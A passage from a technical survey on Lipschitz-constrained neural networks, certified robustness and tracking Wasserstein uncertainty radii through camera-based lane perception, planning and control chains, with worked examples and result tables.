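2. Set W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. The inverse always exists, because xᵀAx = 0 and so xᵀ(I + A)x = ‖x‖², which is positive for every non-zero x.
3. W is then orthogonal. Transposing I − A gives I + A, and the two matrices commute, so all the factors in WᵀW cancel.

If θ is a 2-by-2 matrix whose upper-right entry exceeds its lower-left entry by 0.5, W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53°. No θ gives a rotation by exactly 180° because, as Luo and colleagues note, the map cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with eigenvalue −1.

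Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid the matrix inverse. They divide column i of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. The resulting matrix W has a norm of at most 1 but need not be orthogonal. For θ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the singular values of W are 1 and 0.41.

Convolutions need more work because their matrices are so large. A convolution whose input and output each have 64 channels of 112 by 112 numbers corresponds to a matrix with 645 billion entries. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits this matrix into 12,544 matrices of 64 by 64 complex numbers, one for each spatial frequency. The transform preserves lengths, so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when all the small matrices are, and the Cayley map can be applied to each of them. The resulting kernel covers the whole image, so the network has to compute a Fourier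 transform and its inverse in every such layer, even after training. AOL has a version that avoids these transforms by working on the kernel directly, which leaves an ordinary convolution.

Optimization on the manifold of orthogonal matrices keeps W itself orthogonal at every step. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) remove the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality. They then multiply W by the exponential of a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, because the exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal. When the entries of A are small enough, they approximate the exponential by I + A + A²/2, and they add further terms for larger steps. The three-term formula raises the largest singular value by less than one part in a million per step. To stop these errors from accumulating, they replace W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data.

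According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has found a comparable update for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore uses no convolutions. Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them by one pixel in each of four directions, and then reverses the multiplication. Removing the shifts lowers accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

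Software flaws can still invalidate a guarantee that is correct on paper. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of a published certification program. The check found flaws that let the program certify a model on 98.42% of the MNIST test images, even though attacks within the certified distance succeeded. An engineer should therefore recompute the norms of the finished weights with a method whose estimates approach the true values from above.

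### Activation functions that keep their slope

ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it sets negative inputs to zero, and later 1-Lipschitz layers cannot make up for the loss. Suppose a network has to compute |x|. Its first layer can map x to (x, −x)/√2, which has length |x|. ReLU keeps only the positive entry, |x|/√2, and a last layer with weights (1, 1)/√2 outputs |x|/2. The product bound is 1, but the network's actual Lipschitz constant is 1/2.

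MinMax avoids this by sorting each pair of numbers. It turns (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and a last layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 outputs |x|. Sorting only rearranges the entries, so a small change in the input keeps its length. GroupSort does the same with larger groups. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. This raises its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 85.0%, from 84.4% with MinMax.

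ReLU also works if the layer adds its input back. For example, x − 2 · ReLU(x) equals −|x|, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz networks with such layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded, closed set of inputs. The lane network has a single output, so in principle the limit on L is the only restriction this design places on it, though training may not find the best such network.

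### The price in accuracy

Researchers mostly test 1-Lipschitz networks on image classification. The network assigns each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The difference between two scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, so if the highest score exceeds the second highest by M, no change to the image shorter than M/√2 can change the prediction. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which M/√2 is at least a stated radius.

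Hu and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10, where BRONet is a convolutional design from 2025. The radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 in the Euclidean norm:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
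| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, trained with extra generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The best unconstrained networks classify more than 99% of these images correctly. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the gap is much wider:

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
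|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 0.14 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, trained with extra generated images | 86 million | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

ResNet-50, an ordinary network from 2015 with about 26 million parameters, reaches about 76% accuracy on ImageNet, and the best unconstrained networks reach about 91%. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each of two radii. The two networks have the same Lipschitz constant, but the one for radius 1 needs larger gaps between its scores, and its clean accuracy is 16 percentage points lower.

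Certified accuracy increases with network size, but slowly. In tests with 400 of the ImageNet classes, using 16 times as many parameters raised it from 22.9% to 30.0% at radius 1. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set also adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

These radii are small for a perception system. The lane network has to tolerate the slight brightening of a 224-by-224 image, which shifts the image by 7.8.

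None of these networks is a transformer. Attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so a 1-Lipschitz transformer must replace it. LipsFormer compares tokens by scaled cosine similarity and replaces layer normalization with a step that only subtracts the mean. Such changes can make training more stable, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt, which doesn't use attention, takes its overall layout from LiResNet and uses shifts to combine information from neighbouring pixels.

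### Detection, pose and other perception tasks

There are few results for tasks other than classification, and even fewer for networks that output a measurement such as an offset.

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, constrained an object detector called SSD, which draws boxes around objects and names them. They scored it by mean average precision, which rises with the share of objects found and falls with false detections. They also measured this score after an attack that searches for the most harmful change to the image within a given Euclidean distance. In the table, the attack targets the positions of the boxes:

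| Images | Attack distance | SSD: clean | SSD: attacked | LipSSD: clean | LipSSD: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (street scenes) | 1 | 79.8 | 27.5 | 76.8 | 70.4 |
| LARD (runways) | 1 | 95.1 | 1.6 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Pascal VOC (20 kinds of object) | 3 | 78.7 | 2.6 | 56.6 | 33.2 |

On the street and runway images, the constraint reduces accuracy only slightly, and the detector withstands the attacks much better. These results come from tests against known attacks and are not guarantees. Lébé and colleagues also did not constrain the part of the network that computes the box positions, which is the part most similar to a lane network's output. They left it unconstrained because it is an open question how well Lipschitz networks can do regression.

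In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), Massena, Friedrich and colleagues go beyond ordinary classification to obtain guarantees for segmentation, which is still a form of classification because it assigns a class to every pixel. They built a constrained version of DeepLabV3 and used the product of its layer constants as the certificate.

Kuang and colleagues tested regression with autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it. They required each autoencoder to be 1-Lipschitz in a norm learned during training. On MNIST digits, six existing 1-Lipschitz designs did no better, or hardly better, than principal component analysis, a purely linear method. With 32 numbers per image, the linear method had a mean squared error of 0.0172 and the existing designs had errors between 0.0172 and 0.0202. A new activation function that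 outputs both the cosine and the sine of its input lowered the error to 0.0133. The squared slopes of cosine and sine always sum to 1, so the function's overall slope is always 1. The result suggests that the earlier designs, and not only the constraint, limited accuracy in regression.

A guarantee for an actual measurement comes from Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*. Their network estimates a camera's position and orientation relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign, from an image with only black and white pixels. A geometric model computes the image for any pose. They test the network on a grid of poses with spacing η and record the largest error, e. For every other pose, the error is at most

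e + (η + δ)(L₁L₂ + 1),

where L₁ is the constant of the map from pose to image and L₂ that of the network. Moving from a grid point to a nearby pose changes the true answer by at most η and the network's answer by at most L₁L₂ times as much. The term δ allows for nearby poses that give the same digital image. Santa Cruz and colleagues report that pose estimates from real event-camera images of a traffic sign agreed with the certified bound.

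### The limit set by the task

Suppose two inputs are a distance d apart and their correct outputs differ by Δ. A network that is right about both has

L ≥ Δ/d.

Suppose two inputs are a distance d apart and their target outputs are Δ apart. A network that may be wrong by up to e on each output needs a Lipschitz constant L ≥ (Δ − 2e)/d, whatever its layers, training method or size.

Take 224-by-224 images of a plain grey road with two white lines. Each line covers about 450 pixels and is 0.5 brighter than the asphalt in all three colours. When the car moves sideways by more than the width of a line, the old and new positions of the lines no longer overlap anywhere in the image, because the nearer parts of a line look wider and move farther by the same factor. About 1,800 pixels, or 5,400 numbers, then change by 0.5, so

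d = 0.5 × √5,400 ≈ 37.

This distance is about the same whether the car moves by half a metre or by three, so the required constant grows with the difference in offset:

| Difference in offset | Smallest possible L, in metres per unit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.014 |
| 1 m | 0.027 |
| 3 m | 0.082 |

For the slight brightening, the largest tolerable Lipschitz constants were 0.00064 for W_1, 0.0064 for W_2 and 0.064 for W_∞. A network that reports offsets correctly across three metres of this road has a constant above all of these limits. Even if errors of 0.25 m are allowed on both images, its constant must be at least 0.068.

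Real roads have texture, verges and barriers, which increase d. If all the other numbers in the image also changed by 0.1, d would be 53 and the smallest possible L would be 0.057, just below the W_∞ limit. No scene would allow an L small enough for the W_1 or W_2 limit, because no two images are more than 388 apart. Readings that differ by 3 m therefore require an L of at least 0.0077, which is above both limits.

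Local constants can avoid the problem if the regions are small enough. With lines 15 cm wide, two images of the plain road that are 7.8 apart differ in offset by only about 7 mm, so an accurate network can be almost constant on a ball of radius 7.8. This is enough for a W_∞ shift of 7.8. For a W_2 shift of the same size, the readings had to stay within 0.5 m on a ball of radius 78. No accurate network can meet that condition, because the ball contains images of the plain road with very different offsets.

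### Why scaling the output does not help

Multiplying the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by 0.01 lowers its constant to 0.01, but its readings for two images 37 apart can then differ by at most 0.37 m. Changing the output unit from metres to kilometres instead divides L, Δ and the error that the planner can tolerate by 1,000.

Multiplying L ≥ Δ/d by the input radius ε and dividing by Δ gives a version without units:

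Lε/Δ ≥ ε/d.

Suppose a network's outputs for two images must differ by a certain amount, and the images are a distance d apart. For an input shift of ε, the output radius is then at least ε/d times that amount. With ε = 7.8, d = 37 and a required difference of 3 m, the radius is at least 21% of the difference, or 0.64 m.

### Inputs that are farther apart

The inequality also suggests a remedy, which is to describe the inputs so that d is larger relative to ε. In the maximum norm, the two road images are 0.5 apart and the slight brightening shifts an image by 0.02, so the share falls from 21% to 4%. An accurate network needs a constant of at least 6 in this norm, which is well below the W_∞ limit of 25 but above the W_2 limit of 2.5. This norm suits only changes in overall brightness, because a shadow that darkens a few pixels by 0.5 is now as large a shift as moving the car across the lane.

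Black-and-white images like those of Santa Cruz and colleagues can separate the two kinds of change better. Suppose a preprocessing step marks each pixel as line or not line. Moving the car switches about 1,800 pixels between 0 and 1, so d is about 42. The slight brightening switches none, as long as the threshold is well between the brightness of asphalt and paint. If noise flips 20 pixels, the shift is √20 ≈ 4.5, which is 11% of d, or 0.32 m out of 3 m.

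The threshold has no finite Lipschitz constant, however, because an arbitrarily small change in brightness can flip a pixel. The engineer therefore can't infer much about the shift in the black-and-white images from the shift in the originals, and has to limit the number of flipped pixels directly. Santa Cruz and colleagues state such a limit as a condition of their guarantee. They also require the whole object to be visible, and exclude orientations in which clearly different poses give the same image, because d would be zero for such a pair and no network could tell the poses apart.

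A low-dimensional description can increase the separation further. In a latent space of offset and brightness, two inputs with offsets 3 m apart are at least 3 apart, while the slight brightening shifts an input by only 0.02. The share is then at most 0.7%, but the engineer still has to allow separately for changes in anything other than offset and brightness.

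## Chaining perception, planning and control modules

The planner receives the lane network's readings, and the controller receives the planner's output. Each module can magnify a shift in its input and add its own errors. The engineer therefore has to track the Wasserstein radius through all three modules to find out how far the distribution of steering angles can move.

### Contracts between modules

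If separate teams build the modules, each team needs to know what output to expect from the previous module. Engineers specify this in assume/guarantee contracts, which combine an assumption about a component's input with a guarantee about its output. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) points out that without such contracts, even a small change to one component means verifying the whole system again.

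A Wasserstein contract for a module f consists of an input ball with centre P and radius ε, and an output ball with centre R and radius δ. The module satisfies the contract if every distribution in the input ball leads to a distribution in the output ball. R doesn't have to equal f#P. A team might prefer a simple curve that roughly fits its test outputs. By the triangle inequality, a module with Lipschitz constant L satisfies the contract whenever

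Lε + W_p(f#P, R) ≤ δ.

Now suppose that module 1 guarantees an output distribution within δ₁ of R₁, and module 2 assumes an input distribution within ε₂ of P₂. The distribution that module 2 receives is then at most δ₁ + W_p(R₁, P₂) away from P₂, so the two contracts compose if

δ₁ + W_p(R₁, P₂) ≤ ε₂.

For example, the network team might guarantee a radius of 0.14 m around the distribution of its test readings. If the planner team tested its module on simulated offsets whose distribution is 0.06 m from that of the readings, the planner's guarantee must hold within a radius of at least 0.2 m around the simulated distribution. Both teams must use the same norm and units. A W_2 guarantee satisfies a W_1 assumption with the same radius, but the converse doesn't hold in general.

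Once the contracts compose, a team can replace its module without involving the others, provided that the new module still satisfies the old contract.

Other contracts for uncertain systems limit a probability. *ScenicProver* (2025) uses the probability that a simulated run satisfies a contract, which is a pair of logical formulas about the run. A formula might state, for example, that a vehicle never slows down. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) combines similar local contracts into global ones. The probability of satisfying a contract refers to one distribution of runs, whereas a Wasserstein contract covers every input distribution in a ball.

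### The radius along the chain

Number the modules 0, 1 and 2, and let r_k be the radius of the ball around module k's assumed centre P_k that contains its actual input distribution. Three differences separate the module's actual output distribution from the next centre, P_{k+1}:

- The deployed module may differ slightly from the function f_k that the engineer analysed, for example because the car's computer rounds the weights. If the two outputs never differ by more than m_k, this moves the output distribution by at most m_k.
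- The shift in the input moves the output distribution by at most L_k · r_k.
- The next module's designer may have assumed a centre other than f_k#P_k. This adds the distance c_k between the two centres.

Adding them up gives the recursion

r_{k+1} = L_k · r_k + η_k, where η_k = m_k + c_k.

Applying it three times gives

r₃ = L₀L₁L₂ · r₀ + L₁L₂ · η₀ + L₂ · η₁ + η₂.

Suppose the engineer measures image distance in the maximum norm, so the slight brightening is a shift of 0.02. The network has a Lipschitz constant of 5 metres per unit, which is enough to report offsets across 2.5 m of the plain road. The planner changes the car's target heading by 2 degrees per metre of offset, and the controller turns the steering wheel by 3 degrees per degree of heading. The network's added error is 0.1 m, with 0.04 m from rounding and 0.06 m from the planner team's simulated offsets.

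| Module | Input radius | Constant | Added error | Output radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.02 | 5 | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| Planner | 0.2 m | 2 | 0.05° | 0.45° |
| Controller | 0.45° | 3 | 0 | 1.35° |

The shift in the images contributes 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 degrees to the final radius. The network's added error contributes 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 degrees and the planner's contributes 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 degrees. So 0.75 of the 1.35 degrees comes from these two errors, and would remain even if the images in use had exactly the test distribution.

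The planner team can easily reduce the final radius to 0.99 degrees by testing its module on the network's own test readings instead of simulated offsets, which removes the 0.06 m mismatch. Halving the shift in the images would lower the radius only to 1.05 degrees.

The engineer can also run the recursion backwards from a tolerance. If the steering distribution may move by at most 1 degree, the planner's output radius can be at most 0.33 degrees, the network's at most 0.14 m, and the shift in the images at most 0.0083, which is a uniform brightness change of about two steps on the 0 to 255 scale. If the tolerance is below 0.75 degrees, the bound allows no shift in the images.

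*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a short chain of this kind in a planner that predicts how other road users will move. A generative model approximates the distribution of prediction errors in a new environment to within a Wasserstein distance ε_W. The next step converts the errors into scores for conformal prediction and has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ_min, so the score distribution is off by at most ε_W/σ_min. The planner widens its safety margin to allow for this approximation error.

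### One constant for several modules

The product L₀L₁L₂ can be loose because the modules may stretch most in different directions, as can the layers within a single network.

The TaxiNet controller gives an extreme example. It sets the steering angle to −0.74 times the offset minus 0.44 times the heading. Suppose that a unit of brightness raises the network's offset reading by 0.44 m and lowers its heading reading by 0.74 degrees. The network and controller then each have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 0.86, and the product is 0.74. But the two errors cancel in the steering angle, so the network and controller together have a constant of 0.

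A single constant for the whole chain replaces only the factor in front of r₀. An error that arises after the network's output passes through only the planner and controller, so the engineer also needs a constant for those two together. Suppose the constant for these two modules is 4 instead of 6, and the constant for all three is 12 instead of 30. The final radius is then 12 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.79 degrees, compared with 1.35.

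The method in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* can bound the Lipschitz constant of any run of consecutive layers, so it can provide all of these constants if every module is a feed-forward network. It can also handle a linear controller, because the engineer can multiply the controller's matrix into the last weight matrix before it. It cannot handle a planner that solves an optimization problem at every step. Joint constants also lose part of the advantage of contracts, because changing one module means recomputing every constant that includes it.

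### Separate balls for two outputs

A module with two inputs needs a ball around their joint distribution. A separate ball for each input is not enough, even if both have radius zero.

Let A and B be signals that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. In testing they are always equal, and in use they are always opposite. A module that computes A − B outputs 0 in testing, but 2 or −2 in use. Its output distribution moves by 2, although the individual distributions of A and B do not change. Their joint distribution also moves by 2, from the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

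The subtraction could be part of a monitor that compares two estimates of the car's offset, one from the camera and one from a map, and raises an alarm if they disagree. Separate balls would constrain the average of A − B, which depends only on the two signals' averages, but would not usefully limit the rate of alarms, which also depends on how the signals vary together.

If both signals come from the same image, the engineer can treat the two networks as one module with a pair of outputs. This module's Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is at most √(L_A² + L_B²). Multiplying this bound by the radius of the image ambiguity set gives the radius of a Wasserstein ball for the joint distribution of the outputs.

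Independence also solves the problem if it holds both in testing and in use. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) combines a ball of radius ρ_x for a robot's state with a ball of radius ρ_z for the state of moving obstacles. Drawing the robot pairs and the obstacle pairs independently gives a coupling of the joint distributions, so the joint radius is at most ρ_x + ρ_z. For the Euclidean norm and any Wasserstein order of at least 2, the same coupling gives the smaller bound √(ρ_x² + ρ_z²), so radii of 0.3 m and 0.4 m combine to 0.5 m instead of 0.7 m. *Capture, Propagate, and Control Distributional Uncertainty* contains the matching rule for t independent noise values, where the W_2 radius grows by a factor of √t.

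Hakobyan and colleagues assume that obstacles do not react to the robot. But on a road, an oncoming driver who sees a car drift towards the centre line moves over, so the two cars' positions are dependent. Low sun can also disturb two cameras at once, so their errors are not independent even if the cameras share no hardware.

### Modules that switch

Many modules contain a discontinuous step. A detector reports an object if its score exceeds a threshold, and a classifier selects the class with the highest score. Non-maximum suppression deletes every box that overlaps a higher-scoring one, so a tiny change in the image can decide which of two overlapping boxes with scores of 0.81 and 0.80 remains. A planner may choose between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. None of these steps has a finite Lipschitz constant, and one of them anywhere in the chain makes the product of the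 modules' constants infinite.

A bound is still possible if few of the test inputs lie near the switch. Let L be a constant that holds for all pairs of inputs whose connecting line does not touch the switch, and let D be the largest difference between any two outputs. An input that crosses the switch has to travel at least its distance from it. A W_p ball of radius r allows a total transport cost of r^p, and this budget limits the share κ of the mass that can cross. In the optimal coupling, the pairs that do not cross contribute at most L · r to the average output distance, and those that cross contribute at most κ · D. Therefore

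W_1(h#P, h#Q) ≤ L · r + κ · D,

where h is the switching module.

To calculate κ, the engineer sorts the test inputs by their distance from the switch and allocates the budget to the nearest ones first. Figueiredo and colleagues use this calculation to find the worst-case probability of a collision with their motion planner.

Suppose the planner steers back to the centre for offsets below 0.8 m and starts a lane change at 0.8 m or more. The target headings of the two modes differ by at most 5 degrees, and within each mode the Lipschitz constant is 2 degrees per metre. In testing, 1% of the offsets are 0.1 m from the switch, another 1% are 0.2 m from it, and the rest are at least 0.5 m away. A W_2 radius of 0.05 m limits the mean squared displacement to 0.0025 m². Moving the nearest 1% across the switch uses 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 m² of this, and moving the next 1% uses 0.0004 m². The remaining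 0.002 m² can move at most 0.8% of the offsets by 0.5 m, so κ is 2.8%. The W_1 output radius is then 2 × 0.05 + 0.028 × 5 = 0.24 degrees, more than half of which comes from the switch.

At the chain's input radius of 0.2 m, κ would be 17.8% and the output radius would be 1.3 degrees, compared with 0.45 degrees from the recursion without a switch. The increase is larger for Wasserstein orders above 1. Even at an input radius of 0.05 m, the W_2 output radius is 0.84 degrees, because it depends on the square root of κ.

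Hakobyan and colleagues turn the same calculation into a planning constraint. They prove that the probability of a collision is at most β for every distribution in a W_q ball of radius r if and only if the β share of the nominal distribution nearest the collision set has an average q-th power of distance to that set of at least r^q/β. With β = 1%, q = 2 and r = 0.05 m, the nearest 1% must have a root-mean-square distance of at least 0.5 m. Their simulations estimate this average from 40 samples at β = 5%, so only the two nearest samples decide whether a plan is acceptable, which makes the check a rough approximation of the condition they proved.

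Switches are simpler to handle with the Lévy–Prokhorov sets from the discussion of local constants. If all but a share ρ of the inputs move by less than ε, then all but a share ρ + P(S_ε) of the outputs move by less than Lε, where P(S_ε) is the share of test inputs within ε of the switch. In a chain with several switches, these shares add up.

An engineer could instead remove the jump by blending the two outputs. Spreading the 5-degree change over half a metre of offset adds at most 10 degrees per metre to the planner's constant. But blending a path that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right steers the car into the obstacle. In that case, the planner can choose a side at random, with a probability that changes gradually with its input. The W_1 constant is then finite, as for the detector with random outputs, and every individual path still goes round the obstacle.

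### When the radius exceeds the next assumption

A correct output radius can still be too large for the next module's contract. Suppose the planner team guarantees its constant of 2 only for input radii up to 0.15 m, because larger shifts would move too many offsets across a switch. The network's output radius is 0.2 m, so the contracts do not compose and the chain has no guarantee, even though the planner may work well on the actual road.

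The teams could test the planner on the network's own readings, which would remove the 0.06 m mismatch and reduce the radius to 0.14 m, within the planner contract's assumption. Alternatively, the planner team could offer a second contract with a wider assumption and a larger constant, such as a constant of 4 for radii up to 0.3 m. The contracts would then compose, but the final steering radius would rise from 1.35 to 2.55 degrees.

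The engineer can also measure the shift directly in the readings the planner receives from the network, instead of propagating the image radius. As in testing, the sampling error is much smaller for a single reading than for a whole image. The measured radius replaces L₀ · r₀ + η₀, so the engineer needs neither the network's Lipschitz constant nor a radius for the images.

For one-dimensional distributions, W_1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. With 99% confidence, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap between a true curve and its estimate from N independent samples to √(ln 200/(2N)). If the readings lie on an interval of 3.5 m, the W_1 sampling error is therefore at most 0.057 m for 10,000 readings and 0.018 m for 100,000. If the distribution of 100,000 readings from the new road is 0.04 m from the planner's centre, the planner's input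 radius falls from 0.2 m to 0.058 m, and the steering radius falls from 1.35 to 0.50 degrees.

These readings must come from the road and conditions the guarantee should cover, and collecting 100,000 independent ones takes far more driving than an hour of video records. The result also does not cover a later change in the weather, whereas the image ball covers every shift within its radius in advance.

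For interfaces with several numbers, Figueiredo and colleagues describe a way to learn a ball from samples:

1. Use some of the samples to draw a box, and divide the box into M cells.
2. Count how many of the other samples fall into each cell. The centre of the ball is a distribution on M points, one per cell, weighted by these counts.
3. Calculate a confidence interval for the true probability of each cell.
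4. Find the largest transport cost compatible with these intervals and the size of the cells. Its p-th root is the radius.
5. Bound the probability outside the box separately, since the ball does not cover it.

The tests used five simulated robots with two to six state variables. The planner found a plan in every run when it occasionally replaced a propagated ball with a new one learned from fresh samples. It never found one without these replacements, even with the same total number of search steps. Each set of samples came from simulating the robot with recorded noise. For a camera pipeline, simulation can replace new recordings only if the simulated images have the same distribution as images of the real road, so the engineer usually has to record new data.

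Hakobyan and colleagues also give a formula for the sampling radius, but the printed formula gives a radius that is too small. It relies on a theorem by Fournier and Guillin that bounds a power of the distance, so the engineer still has to take the corresponding root. For W_2 this is the square root, so a value of 0.01 from the printed formula corresponds to a radius of 0.1.

Measuring the readings alone can miss a dangerous fault. Suppose the test offsets are spread symmetrically about the centre, and a software update mirrors the camera image. Every reading changes sign but their distribution stays the same, so the measured shift is zero even though the car steers away from the centre. To detect this, the engineer has to record each reading together with the true offset, for example from a precise positioning system, because the car's safety depends on the joint distribution of the reading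 and the true state.

### Perception contracts

Perception contracts directly specify which readings are acceptable in each true state. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the camera and network with a function M that assigns a set of possible readings to each state of the car. If each set contains every reading the network can produce in that state, under any lighting and on any road surface, then a proof that the car is safe with M also holds for the car with the network.

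The controller determines the size of each set. Hsieh and colleagues divide the car's states into cells and fit a linear function that predicts the average reading from the true offset and heading. A solver then finds the reading closest to the prediction that would make the controller violate an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step. The set of acceptable readings is a ball around the predicted reading, with a radius just below the distance to that violating reading. The Lipschitz calculation goes in the opposite direction, starting from the images and working forwards.

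Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electric car with LaneNet, driving at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. The cells covered offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15 degrees. With at least 300 images per cell, the true share of acceptable readings is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share, with 90% confidence. On the finest grid, which had 160 cells, several had a measured share above 90%. Near the lane's centre, the share was close to zero because the invariant required that the car's tracking error never increase, which leaves almost no room for a wrong reading when the error is already zero. A looser invariant, which only required the error to stay below a fixed limit, removed this problem. States near the edge with the car pointing outwards still failed, and Hsieh and colleagues consider these truly unsafe. A robot that drives between crop rows showed the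 same pattern.

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the balls with contracts, which are logical conditions on the true state and the reading. A learning algorithm proposes a contract that includes all the safe readings in the training set. A solver then searches for a reading that meets the contract but breaks the invariant, and the algorithm uses any such reading to revise the contract. For the same car, the paper used 24,144 simulated images and divided the states into 40 regions. In 30 of these, every training image led to safe steering. When the contracts had to hold for all speeds from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, the algorithm found one for each of the 40 regions. For the crop robot, it used 7,733 images and found a contract for each of the 25 regions.

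A direct comparison at a constant speed shows what the more flexible shapes gain and cost:

| | Astorga and colleagues | Hsieh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 94 s | 5 s |
| Safe training readings included, safe regions | 100% | 94.7% |
| Safe training readings included, other regions | 100% | 50.9% |
| Test readings classified correctly, safe regions | 99.9% | 96.4% |
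| Test readings classified correctly, other regions | 96.4% | 56.8% |

The last two rows measure how well a contract separates safe readings from unsafe ones, not how often the car is safe. The network produces unsafe readings in some regions, and Astorga and colleagues state that the car with this network is not safe. They also accepted the contract in cases where the solver returned only false counterexamples, although this is not a complete proof.

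Later work extends perception contracts to new systems and questions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) applies them to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates, and identifies conditions, such as a low sun, that can make the system unsafe. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) look for the range of environments in which a vision-based system remains stable. At run time, a planner has the reading but not the true state, so *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) maps each reading to a set of possible errors. Miao and colleagues also invert a contract, to correct a car's perception as the car drives.

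Perception contracts need no distance between images and no Lipschitz constant for the network. They also allow larger errors in the middle of the lane than at its edge, which a single radius cannot do. But nobody can prove that a network satisfies a contract, because there is no formal description of which images belong to which state. The evidence is a pass rate on test images, and Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating this rate as the probability that the system is safe, since states and conditions may occur with different frequencies on the road than in the test.

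A Wasserstein radius can extend the pass rate to shifted distributions. Suppose a shift changes the images but not the car's true states, and moves the distribution of readings by at most 0.02 m in W_2, computed over only those transport plans that pair images with the same true state. If 1% of the test readings violate the contract or come within 0.25 m of doing so, then at most 1% + (0.02/0.25)² ≈ 1.6% of readings violate it after the shift. The 0.02 m bound has to come from a Lipschitz bound on the network or from labelled recordings on the new road.

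## Feedback loops and growth of the radius over time

The modules on a moving car run many times a second, and each steering angle affects where the car is when the camera takes its next image. A shift in the car's position therefore passes through the same modules again at the next step. The radius stays below a fixed limit if one pass through the loop is a contraction, meaning its Lipschitz constant is below 1, but the bound on the radius grows exponentially if the constant is above 1.

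### The closed-loop map

Let s be the car's state, such as its offset and heading. The camera is a function q that turns the state into an image. The lane network f turns the image into a reading, the planner and controller π turn the reading into a steering angle, and g describes how the car moves. One pass through the loop is then

s_{t+1} = g(s_t, π(f(q(s_t)))) + w_t,

where w_t is noise, such as gusts of wind. Multiplying constants along the chain gives a one-step constant of at most

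G_s + G_u · L_π · L_f · L_q,

where G_s and G_u limit how strongly the next state reacts to the current state and to the steering angle.

Engineers usually know g and π, and they can bound L_f from the network's weights. They rarely know L_q, because nobody has a formula for how a real road looks from every position. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) treats q as unknown.

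This formula would not be useful even with a good estimate of L_q. On the plain grey road with two white lines, moving the car by about 7 mm changes the image by 7.8, so L_q is at least about 1,100 per metre. A network that outputs correct offsets across three metres of this road has an L_f of at least 0.082, so L_f · L_q is at least 90. Suppose the state is only the offset, and the planner and controller move the car back by a fifth of the network's output at each step. The formula then gives a constant of at least 1 + 0.2 × 90 = 19, so after three steps the bound on a difference that started at 1 mm is almost 7 m.

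This bound is so loose because an accurate network nearly undoes what the camera does, and because steering moves the car back towards the centre. To use both facts, we can write the reading as s + e(s), where e(s) is the network's error at offset s. One step takes s to 0.8s − 0.2e(s), plus noise. If the error function has Lipschitz constant S, the loop's constant is at most

L = 0.8 + 0.2S.

For S = 0.5, the reading can change by up to 1.5 m per metre of offset, so perception is not a contraction. The whole loop still contracts, with a constant of 0.9, because the feedback is stabilizing.

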